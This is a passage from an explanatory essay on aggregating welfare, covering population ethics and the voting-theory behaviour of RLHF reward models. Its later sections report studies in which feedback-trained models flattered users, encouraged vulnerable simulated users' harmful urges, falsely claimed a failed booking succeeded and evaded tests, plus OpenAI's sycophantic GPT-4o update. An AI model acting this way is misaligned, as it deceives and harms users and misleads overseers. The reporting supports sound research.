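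It also leads to an objection that Parfit raised in *Reasons and Persons*. If the average covers everyone who has ever lived, whether it is good to have a child depends partly on how well off the ancient Egyptians were. Parfit thought it absurd that research in Egyptology could be relevant to that decision. (Rank-weighting has a similar problem, as the previous section explained.)

Another of his cases compares two futures. In the first, people everywhere have good lives, and the French are slightly better off than everyone else. In the second, a disease makes nearly everyone outside France sterile, which leaves future French people a little worse off. If the French are a tenth of the population in the first future and have a wellbeing of 9, while everyone else is at 8, the average is 8.1. If only the French are left in the second future, at 8.9, the average is higher even though the French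 are worse off and billions of other good lives never happen.

Parfit's most extreme case, quoted in a footnote to *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (Arrhenius, 2000), is about people whose lives are worse than nothing. Sadistic tyrants torture almost everybody and truthfully promise that any new children will suffer slightly less than their parents. The children would raise the average, so maximising it means having them.

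### The sadistic conclusion

Arrhenius calls a related problem the *sadistic conclusion*. A theory has this problem if it implies that adding people whose lives are bad for them can be better than adding people whose lives are good for them, when neither addition affects anyone else. Here 0 stands for a neutral life, one no better or worse for the person than a life with nothing good or bad in it.

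Suppose one person exists, with a wellbeing of 100. We can add either two people at +1, whose lives are just worth living, or one person at −1, whose life is worse than nothing. The average is (100 + 1 + 1) / 3, or 34, in the first case and (100 − 1) / 2, or 49.5, in the second. Adding the person at −1 is therefore better on the average view, because two people at +1 lower the average more than one person at −1 does.

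### Changing to the total

Adding up wellbeing instead of averaging it avoids these results. The two happy people bring the total to 102, and the unhappy one brings it to 99. The total also falls from 70 to 64 when the two users at the start of this section leave and the calculation counts only the eight who remain.

But the total has a well-known problem too. Ten billion people with a wellbeing of 10 each have a total of 100 billion, and a trillion people at 0.2 have 200 billion. If a higher total is always better, the second population is better, though each life in it is barely worth living. However good the lives in the first population are, a large enough number of barely good lives has a higher total. Parfit called this the *repugnant conclusion*. Arrhenius, adapting Parfit, describes a life barely worth living as one of assembly-line work, potatoes and Muzak.

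Several theorists have looked for a measure between the average and the total. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed multiplying the average by a number that grows with the population, but ever more slowly and never past a fixed limit. Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson proposed subtracting a fixed *critical level* from each person's wellbeing before adding up, so that a life must be better than merely worth living to count in a population's favour. The table applies both ideas to the previous example, with each extra person raising Ng's multiplier by 90% as much as the one before.

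| Formula | Add two people at +1 | Add one person at −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 34 | 49.5 |
| Total | 102 | 99 |
| Ng's formula | 92 | 94 |
| Critical level of 5 | 87 | 89 |

Both compromises avoid the repugnant conclusion but imply the sadistic one. *Revisiting variable-value population principles* proves that any principle with a fairly mild mathematical property implies the sadistic conclusion if it avoids the repugnant one. Arrhenius's more general theorem shows that any ranking of populations by wellbeing that meets three reasonable conditions implies the repugnant conclusion, the sadistic conclusion, or a preference for some unequal population over an equal one of the same size with higher average wellbeing.

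In 2021, 29 philosophers, economists and demographers published a joint statement in the journal *Utilitas* arguing that the repugnant conclusion had received too much attention. They agreed that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the conclusion, and that research should no longer aim mainly to avoid it. Their reasons differed, and some of them think the conclusion is true. Budolfson and Spears (2022) also play down its importance for theory and policy in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*.

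A joint statement doesn't show that the repugnant conclusion is acceptable, and someone who finds it impossible to believe can reasonably keep looking for an alternative. But the statement does weaken the case for averaging, because avoiding the repugnant conclusion is one of the average view's main attractions, and that hardly seems worth accepting what the view implies about the tyrants' children.

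### Keeping track of who is in the count

For patients, pupils and users, most of these problems have practical remedies. The most effective is to list the people who count before anyone knows how they will fare. Medical researchers do this when they analyse a trial by *intention to treat*, counting patients in the group they were assigned to even if they stop the treatment.

Dranove and colleagues similarly suggest that report cards could cover everyone with an illness instead of only those who have an operation. California and Wisconsin already published death rates by illness, and the researchers found no robust evidence that this changed who had surgery there. This only weakly supports the suggestion, because those states used less detailed data and their reports probably had little influence.

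A fixed list can also leave people out. *The Causal Effect of Student Mobility on Standardized Test Performance* reports that large numbers of pupils transferring into a district may lower its test results. The 2002 law protected schools from this by excluding pupils who had been at the school for less than a full academic year. But a child who changed schools every few months might not count towards any school's rating.

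Counting leavers is harder because their later scores are often missing, but an analyst can still work out the range of possible averages. If the two users who left could now score anywhere from 0 to 10, the mean of the original ten is between 6.4 and 8.4, so the data don't show whether it has risen or fallen from 7.0. Using their last known scores gives 7.0 again, but this assumes that their scores haven't changed since they left.

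The simplest precaution is to report entries and exits alongside the average. The figures for the service with premium and basic members would be as follows.

| | People | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed | 70 | 6.86 | 6.36 |
| Left | 30 | 4.0 | Unknown |
| Joined | 30 | Unknown | 7.5 |
| Published average | 100 | 6.0 | 6.7 |

The first row shows the loss of half a point that the published average conceals.

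Policies that affect births and deaths are harder to assess. People who die can stay on the list, but somebody has to decide what score to give them, which again requires a meaningful zero. Nobody can list in advance the people who will be born, because who is born depends on the policy. An agency can still publish the population size next to its average, so readers can see whether a higher average came with fewer people.

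## What does a language model trained on pooled feedback optimise?

To train a language model on pooled feedback, developers fit a single scale to many people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the model towards answers that score highly on it. Under idealised conditions, this scale ranks answers by Borda count, which can differ from ranking them by average utility. The model can therefore have the faults of averaging without achieving high average utility.

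### From comparisons to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents, then learns from example answers that people have written. Good examples are expensive, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that qualities such as tone or creativity rarely have one correct answer to copy. People find it much easier to say which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these judgements in three steps.

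First, annotators see a prompt with two answers and choose the one they prefer. Developers pool the choices of many annotators.

Second, developers fit a *reward model*, which gives each answer a single number, its reward. They often build it from a language model by swapping the last layer for one that outputs a number. The Bradley–Terry model links rewards to choices by treating the chance that someone prefers answer *y* to answer *z* as

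*σ(r(y) − r(z))*, where *σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))*.

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred over the other. A response whose reward is one point higher has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is three points higher has a 95% chance. Training sets the rewards to make the annotators' actual choices as likely as possible. Only the differences between rewards matter, since adding ten to every reward changes none of the chances.

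The formula does not include who made each choice. If Ann prefers one answer and Bob prefers the other, their disagreement is treated as if one person had wavered between the two. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) describe the result in *Distortion of AI Alignment* as the utility of a "mythical" user whose tastes best explain everybody's choices.

Third, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce answers with higher rewards. The reward model has faults that the language model could exploit, so developers add a penalty for drifting from the *base model*, the one they started with. Training then aims to maximise

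*average reward − λ × drift*.

Drift is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the ideal solution, in which an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times *e^(r/λ)*, where *r* is the answer's reward. Suppose the base model gives two answers equally often, and one has a reward 0.5 higher than the other. At a *λ* of 1, the trained model gives the higher-scoring answer 62% of the time. At a *λ* of 0.1, it does so 99.3% of the time, so a small difference in reward can nearly eliminate an answer.

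### Why the fit is a Borda count

Take a single prompt, and let *P(y, z)* be the share of people who prefer *y* to *z*. Suppose developers know this share for every pair, weight all pairs equally, and can give each answer any reward they like. The Bradley–Terry fit then minimises

*L = −Σ P(y, z) log σ(r(y) − r(z))*,

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different answers. Each pair therefore appears twice, once in each order. The derivative of *log σ(t)* is *1 − σ(t)*, and *P(z, y)* is *1 − P(y, z)*, so the two terms for *y* and *z* together contribute

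*σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z)*

to the derivative of *L* with respect to *r(y)*. At the minimum these contributions add up to zero, which means that

*Σ P(y, z) = Σ σ(r(y) − r(z))*,

with both sums running over every other answer *z*.

The left side is the average number of answers that people rank below *y*, which is *y*'s Borda count divided by the number of people. The right side is the same average as predicted from the fitted rewards. Adding ½ to both sides, for the comparison of *y* with itself, makes the right side a sum over all the answers. That sum depends on *y* only through *r(y)* and increases with it. One answer therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

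If one answer wins every comparison, its ideal reward is infinite. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) avoid this in *Distributional Preference Learning* by adding a small penalty on large rewards, and prove that the rewards still rank answers by Borda count.

In the earlier Borda count example, three voters rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A. If A, B and C are answers to a prompt, the fit gives the following rewards, with A set at 0.

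| Answer | Answers it beats, on average | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0 |
| B | 1.4 | 0.31 |
| C | 0.4 | −1.24 |

These rewards imply that 58% of people would choose B over A, when only 40% would. No set of three rewards can match all three comparisons, and the best-fitting set reverses the majority preference in the most important one.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 method for rating players in a tournament. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and Lester Ford in 1957, but they all assumed that a single set of scores had generated the data. In 2009 Lowell Anderson and colleagues stated the link with Borda in nearly its present form, and Siththaranjan and colleagues later applied it to RLHF.

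Borda rewards answers that are widely acceptable. It often favours a sensible compromise over an answer that a narrow majority loves and everyone else hates, but critics say it also favours bland answers over distinctive ones. As with most voting rules, annotators can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their rankings.

Before fitting the model, many developers simplify the data by replacing a split vote on a pair of answers with the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues note that this changes the voting rule. The fit then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, which social choice theorists call the *Copeland rule*. Among the five voters, A wins both of its contests, so the top two answers swap places and A comes first.

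### Missing the average

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a chatbot to help American students apply to college. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for students from low-income families. Most users are well off and would rather see something else, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often. Poorer students then miss advice that might have helped them afford college.

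The table adds some illustrative utilities, on a scale that is comparable between people.

| | 80% of users | 20% of users | Average utility | Share who prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other content | 0.1 | 0 | 0.08 | 80% |
| Grant information | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 20% |

Grant information has two and a half times the average utility of the other content, but it loses 80% of the comparisons. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these two options scores the other content 1.39 higher, which is the natural logarithm of 4. If the base model offers each equally often, the trained model mentions the grant 20% of the time at a *λ* of 1, and 0.4% of the time at a *λ* of 0.25.

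Critics of averaging usually worry that small gains to many people will outweigh a large loss to a few. Here, maximising the average would have protected the few, but RLHF doesn't do that because the comparisons don't record how much each student has at stake.

RLHF doesn't always go wrong like this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted model ranks answers by average utility if people's departures from the average are independent across answers and follow the same distribution for each. The result holds except for some unusual distributions. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet the condition because users differ far more about the grant than about other content. Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that giving less weight to extreme preferences can be a safeguard, since a system that catered to whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous.

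The same problem arises when annotators apply different standards. In a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, annotators chose the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the less harmful answer in the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted reward models to each half and to the full dataset, then tested them on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer.

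| Fitted to | Harmful answer scored above safe one | Agreement with people on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model is nearly as good at judging helpfulness as the first model, but it rates the harmful answer higher on a quarter of the jailbreaks. The data don't record which standard each annotator was using, so the model has to trade one standard off against the other in every case.

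### Why comparisons can't reveal average utility

The students in the Pell Grant example always choose what they prefer, but real people are less consistent. Someone who barely prefers *y* will sometimes choose *x*, while someone who strongly prefers *y* almost never will. How often people choose each option therefore gives some information about how strongly they feel, but not enough.

Suppose each person chooses *y* over *x* with probability *σ(5d)*, where *d* is how much better *y* is for them. The 5 sets the slope of the curve, and a steeper slope means more consistent choices. The table shows two populations.

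| Effect of *y* compared with *x* | Share of choices for *y* | Average effect of *y* |
|---|---|---|
| 80% gain 0.2 and 20% lose 1 | 58.6% | −0.04 |
| Everyone gains about 0.07 | 58.6% | +0.07 |

In the first population, people who gain from *y* choose it 73.1% of the time and people who lose from it choose it 0.7% of the time, which gives an overall rate of 58.6%. In the second, everyone chooses *y* 58.6% of the time. A developer can't tell the two populations apart from pooled choices between *x* and *y*, however many they collect, even though *y* raises average utility in one population and lowers it in the other.

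This happens because the logistic curve flattens out, since nobody can choose *x* more than 100% of the time. A loss of 1 is five times as large as a gain of 0.2, but it moves a person's choices only about twice as far from 50%. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that for any method of fitting rewards, even with unlimited data, some pair of annotators has mean rewards arbitrarily far from the method's output.

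Pooling causes much of the problem. If a developer could ask one person the same question many times and get independent answers, the developer could tell how strongly that person felt. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons per person can be enough to recover the mix of preferences in a population, under certain assumptions about its structure. But developers have to keep track of which answers came from the same person, and the standard fit ignores that information.

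### How much average utility can RLHF lose?

A method that can't find the answer with the highest average utility might still get close. To measure how close, Gölz and colleagues divide the best achievable average utility by the average utility the method delivers. In the Pell Grant example, this ratio is 2.5 if the trained model never mentions the grant. The method's *distortion* is the largest such ratio over all possible populations, assuming utilities run from 0 to 1 and people choose with a logistic slope of *β*.

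Some distortion is unavoidable. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a ratio better than

*(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))*

when there are many possible answers. This is about *β*/2 when *β* is large, and about 2.53 when *β* is 5.

The proof uses a population whose choices split about 50–50 between every pair of answers. With a slope of 5, suppose 2.5% of users give one special answer a utility of 1 and every other answer 0, while the remaining 97.5% give the special answer 0 and every other answer 0.01. The split is even because the minority's strong preference offsets the majority's weak one. The special answer has an average utility of 0.025, compared with about 0.010 for each of the others, but the comparisons don't show which answer is special. A method can therefore do no better than picking at random, and with enough answers it will almost always pick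 one of the others.

The limit falls towards 1, a perfect score, as people become less consistent. If people always choose what they prefer, their choices don't show how strongly they prefer it. When *β* is small, however, the logistic curve is nearly straight over the whole range of utilities, so the frequency of choices closely tracks average differences in utility.

RLHF does worse than this limit, and the drift penalty can make it much worse. (Gölz and colleagues analyse a fixed limit on drift, and show that a penalty is equivalent to one.)

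| | Without a limit on drift | With a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least about *β*/2 | At least about *β*/2 |
| RLHF | At least about *β*, and at most of order *β²* | Can grow exponentially with *β* |

If drift is limited and the two answers in a comparison aren't drawn independently, RLHF's distortion can be arbitrarily large, even for a fixed *β*. *Nash learning*, an alternative to RLHF discussed later, achieves the *β*/2 limit in both columns.

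Three answers are enough to show why drift matters. Using the same slope of 5, suppose users value them as follows.

| | 97% of users | 3% of users | Average utility | Share who choose it over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 | 3.2% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.03 | 3.6% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.97 | – |

C is by far the best answer. Suppose almost every comparison involves C, but the base model almost never produces it and the limit on drift prevents it from learning to. The trained model can therefore only produce A or B. In a direct comparison 71% of users would pick A, but the data contain hardly any such comparisons, so the rewards for A and B depend almost entirely on how each does against C. B does slightly better against C because it has a few keen supporters. As a result, RLHF trains the model to produce B, although B has less than a sixth of A's average utility.

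This is a contrived case, and a worst-case ratio doesn't show what usually happens. The example only works if the compared answers are very different from those the base model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared answers come from the base model, though the distortion can still be at least about *β*. The same bounds apply to public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which has ranked language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes.

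### Near-duplicate answers

Slightly worse copies of an option, such as C among the five voters, can distort a Borda count. Language models produce such copies without anyone planning it, because a model that answers the same prompt many times tends to give the same few answers in different words. How often each answer appears depends on the model that wrote it, and is weak evidence of what people want.

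Procaccia and colleagues call a method *robust to approximate clones* if adding an answer very similar to an existing one leaves the two with nearly equal rewards and hardly changes any other reward. They prove that the standard fit fails this test, even when the data reflect the population's preferences exactly.

They also ran a small experiment with the prompt "Describe Paris". The language model GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. In the original set, descriptions about romance had the highest average reward. After the researchers added near-copies of some descriptions, those about art did, though the annotators' tastes hadn't changed.

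The annotators weren't human, and Procaccia and colleagues say the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in practice. They propose a fix that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, and it kept the rewards roughly stable in the experiment. But the fix requires a measure of similarity, and somebody has to decide whether two answers that differ by one important word count as close.

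### When everyone agrees and the reward doesn't

If a reward model could set the reward for each answer independently, an answer that everybody ranks above another would get a higher reward, because it must have a higher Borda count. But a real reward model has to score answers it has never seen, so it calculates rewards from features of the answers, and changing the reward for one answer changes the rewards for others.

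*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can reverse a unanimous preference. The paper studies linear rewards, where an answer's reward is a weighted sum of its numerical features. The table shows the paper's construction applied to six answers with two features each.

| Answer | Features | Rank for 80% of people | Rank for 20% of people | Fitted reward |
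|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1 | 1st | 6th | 1.94 |
| A′ | 1.9, 1 | 2nd | 5th | 1.85 |
| B | 1, 1 | 3rd | 4th | 1.01 |
| B′ | 0.9, 1 | 4th | 3rd | 0.92 |
| C′ | −0.1, 0.05 | 5th | 1st | −0.09 |
| C | 0, 0 | 6th | 2nd | 0 |

The difference between C and C′ is small and everyone prefers C′, but the fit gives C the higher reward. Its weights are about 0.93 for the first feature and 0.08 for the second. A large weight on the first feature helps predict most of the comparisons, and C′ has slightly less of that feature than C. Ranking C′ above C would require a weight on the second feature more than twice the weight on the first, which would worsen the fit's predictions for the other pairs, where the differences are larger and people disagree.

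In this example, the fit also fails to reproduce the ranking that 80% of people share, even though a linear model with weights of 1 and 4 would match it exactly.

Ge and colleagues prove the same result for a broad family of fitting methods that includes Bradley–Terry, and Halpern and colleagues report that later work extends it to richer types of reward model. The proof shows that a reversal is possible, but not that it is common. The two answers in the example also barely differ. Still, every standard voting method passes this test, and people who all prefer the same answer might reasonably expect a system trained on their choices to rank it higher.

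### Do annotators have stable preferences?

These results assume that each annotator has preferences to report. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that annotators often have none, especially on questions of value, and that some make up an answer because the task requires one. They searched two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for people who had judged the same or similar material more than once.

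In PRISM, one annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, one annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to an equivalent request in different words. These are extreme cases, but 16.7% of 281 pairs of ratings for equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points.

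Random errors would tend to cancel out in a large sample, but these errors don't seem random. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent people changed whether the majority judged the prompt harmful. Removing any group would flip some close votes, but the 13-point gap suggests that the changes weren't due to chance alone. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't test whether removing these people leads to a better reward model.

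Both datasets also use ratings, and as with life-satisfaction scores, a person may use the scale differently from one day to the next. Someone who rates a greeting 10 on Monday and 100 on Friday might still choose consistently between two greetings, so the study is stronger evidence against averaging ratings than against pooling comparisons.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines what happens to minority views when developers reduce several judgements to one. It uses HateXplain, a collection of posts that were each labelled by three people as hateful, offensive or normal. The labellers disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. A model trained on the majority labels correctly labelled about 80% of agreed posts and 58% of disputed ones. On the disputed posts, about 30% of its predictions matched a label that only a minority had chosen.

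Some of that drop is inevitable, because the study counts a prediction as correct only if it matches the majority label, which is harder to predict for disputed posts. Training on the full split of votes instead of the majority label hardly changed the results, so majority voting may not be the main cause of the drop. Muhumuza and colleagues say they didn't test RLHF.

*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked 20 Malaysians which of three answers to a prompt were acceptable, and let them accept more than one. For example, if asked the year of Malaysia's independence, people might reasonably accept either 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. Three people judged the answers to each prompt. For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two answers had majority support, so picking a single winner would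 discard an answer that most of the judges accepted.

That figure is less striking than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If each answer had independently had a 65% chance of being accepted each time it was judged, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support. The result shows that people often find several answers acceptable. Some participants' written explanations suggest that these answers reflect different cultural viewpoints, but the result itself doesn't show this. A reward model can also give two acceptable answers similar scores. The lower-scoring answer then disappears only if training turns a small difference in reward into a large difference in how often the language model gives each answer.

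### Where practice differs from the theory

The Borda theorem assumes that developers know how people would choose between every pair of answers. In practice, a language model often writes new answers for each comparison, so a given pair may appear only once. The reward model has to estimate the missing preferences from comparisons of similar answers, so the result depends partly on which answers it treats as similar.

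The example with six answers used fixed features, but developers usually train a reward model's features along with its rewards. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show that more detailed features can reveal disagreements that no single score can represent. Suppose three answers form a Condorcet cycle in which each majority is two-thirds. Matching each majority would require a lead of 0.69 in reward at every step round the cycle, but the leads must add up to zero. The best fit therefore gives all three answers the same reward and predicts a 50–50 split for each pair. In tests on real preference data, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

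Many developers skip the separate reward model and use *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons. In Gölz and colleagues' setting, DPO is equivalent to RLHF and has the same distortion.

Other methods use less human feedback or none. Liu and colleagues describe training in which another AI system judges the answers, and training with *verifiable rewards*, where the reward comes from a check such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. That check doesn't depend on people's preferences, so the Borda theorem doesn't apply to it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that human feedback may matter less as these methods spread, but note that it remains central to safety training and personalisation. An AI judge may also need instructions about what makes an answer good, and if people disagree about those instructions, someone still has to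 decide how to combine their views.

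## What has happened when systems were set to maximise an aggregate?

Training that maximises average approval rewards any change that raises someone's rating, whether or not it helps them. Suppose users rate a chatbot's answers from 0 to 1, and 2% of them would rate a harmful answer 0.5 higher than a good one. If those users get harmful answers instead of good ones and everyone else's answers stay the same, the mean rating rises by 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.01. An improvement that raised every user's rating by 0.01 would have the same effect on the mean.

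This wouldn't work if the chatbot had to answer everyone in the same way. If the other 98% would rate the harmful answer 0.3 lower, giving it to everybody would reduce the mean by 0.284. But a chatbot's answers depend on what the user has written, so training can favour harmful answers for some users and good answers for others. The chatbot doesn't have to pick out the 2% with certainty, either. If *p* is the chance that a user who writes in a particular way belongs to the 2%, the harmful answer has the higher expected rating when

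*0.5p > 0.3(1 − p)*,

which holds if *p* is above 37.5%. At a *p* of 40%, most of the people who get the harmful answer would have preferred the good one.

The harm would barely change a test score averaged over all users, because only 2% of answers would be harmful. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing no harmful answers. Standard test questions might not contain the cues that lead to harmful answers, in which case the score wouldn't change at all. Yet if the service had 100 million users, two million of them would be getting harmful answers.

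### An experiment with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that training can produce this pattern without anyone intending it. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated each conversation with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers trained the model towards conversations with good ratings and away from those with bad ones, then repeated the process with new conversations. They used about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds.

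| Setting | The simulated user | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Wants to act on a harmful urge, such as taking drugs | Encouraged the urge |
| Booking help | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Claimed the booking had succeeded, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice about an action | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | Left out the drawbacks, so more users went ahead |
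| Political questions | Reveals an opinion | Agreed strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Williams and colleagues also saw it in several of Google's Gemma-2 models, including one more than three times the size of the Llama model.

In these first tests, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour. That is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would value hearing a difficult truth, so Williams and colleagues created two kinds of user for that setting. Some had background details suggesting that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded encouragement. The others seemed independent and rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were of the first kind, the trained model encouraged their harmful urges and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It did this even without being told outright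 that these users were gullible.

Williams and colleagues then ran published tests for toxic language and *sycophancy* (excessive flattery or agreement). The scores often hardly changed, even when all the users in training rewarded harm. When only 2% of users did, the trained model's scores were no different from the original's. The model's written reasoning was also little help in detecting the harm, because in it the model nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

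Two remedies only partly worked. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harm but improved the test scores, which could give a developer false confidence. Discarding conversations that another language model had judged harmful worked better in some settings, but in the booking setting it replaced lies about the booking with attempts to discourage the user, which are harder to detect.

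The experiment doesn't show how many real people would reward harmful answers, because the researchers built that behaviour into the simulation. They concede that one setting was unrealistic because users who chose the harmful action always had a good experience. The background details may also have made vulnerable users easier to recognise than they would be in real life, although a chatbot that remembers months of conversations might have enough information to recognise them too. Williams and colleagues argue that the result matters as long as a small share of real users behave this way, and that running the same experiment on real people would be costly and possibly unethical.

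Williams and colleagues also point out that targeting is harder when the ratings come from paid annotators. The model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge an answer, so training can exploit only weaknesses that are common among annotators. They cite evidence that such weaknesses exist from an experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which RLHF led models to mislead real people about factual and coding questions.

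### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. This update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also thought the user ratings had probably made things worse by favouring agreeable answers. It didn't separate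 the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, so the episode is weak evidence about how much the ratings contributed.

It is much better evidence about testing. Before the release, the results of OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company compares aggregate figures such as ratings and usage. These users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions, and later said this was "the wrong call".

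The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem because it relied partly on the same kind of rating that training was meant to raise. If flattery produces more thumbs up, training will reinforce it and the test will then count it as an improvement.

The release finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It also promised that problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, could block a release even if the A/B tests looked good. OpenAI said it would add evaluations of sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release.

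### How people rate flattering advice

OpenAI's account doesn't show whether the people who liked the update were worse off for using it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) provides some evidence. The study first compared 11 language models with people who had answered similar requests for advice, and the models approved of the user's actions 49% more often. It also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average. Newer systems have since replaced GPT-4o and some of the other models tested, so these percentages may not hold today.

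Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in a dispute taken from the forum and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they recalled a real dispute of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. The table gives the estimated effect of approval compared with disapproval, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

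| | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to ask the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People who had read an approving reply about their dispute were less willing to put things right, but they rated the reply higher, trusted its source more and were keener to come back. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

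The effects were smallest for real disputes, which are the best guide to ordinary use. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, so disapproving replies could account for part of each difference by making people more apologetic or less satisfied. They measured people's intentions after a single conversation and didn't track what happened to their relationships. An apology isn't always the right response, and the researchers had only one side's account of the real disputes. The study therefore doesn't show that approval lowered anyone's wellbeing, but it does show that a high rating can go along with advice that leaves people less willing to repair a relationship.

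### Is averaging to blame?

Averaging people's ratings and relying on inaccurate ratings can each cause harm without the other. The table shows the two problems separately, using made-up changes in ratings and wellbeing on the same scale.

| | Rating, 98% of users | Rating, other 2% | Mean rating | Wellbeing, 98% of users | Wellbeing, other 2% | Mean wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery for everyone | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
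| A trade-off between users | +0.1 | −0.5 | +0.088 | +0.1 | −0.5 | +0.088 |
| Targeted harm | 0 | +0.5 | +0.01 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.01 |

Flattery for everyone would be a problem even if a chatbot had only one user, because the fault is in treating approval as a measure of wellbeing. The findings of Cheng and colleagues fit this row best, because the effects remained after they accounted for participants' demographics, personality and attitudes to AI. Training a separate model on each person's ratings wouldn't help, and Williams and colleagues expect it to make targeted harm worse.

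In the trade-off, which is the usual objection to averaging, the ratings are accurate but other people's gains outweigh the loss to the 2%. Two remedies from earlier sections can help here, breaking down the ratings and using a formula that gives enough priority to the worst off.

Neither remedy works against targeted harm, because the people who are harmed give higher ratings. Giving extra weight to the least satisfied users could even strengthen the incentive to mislead them, if vulnerable people tend to start with low ratings. Averaging also makes a large harm to a few people look like a tiny change. But the original mistake is in the ratings, and average wellbeing would have moved in the right direction if anyone had measured it. The experiment with simulated users and the GPT-4o update are therefore good evidence against maximising approval, but much weaker evidence against maximising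 wellbeing.

### Ranking patients for a liver

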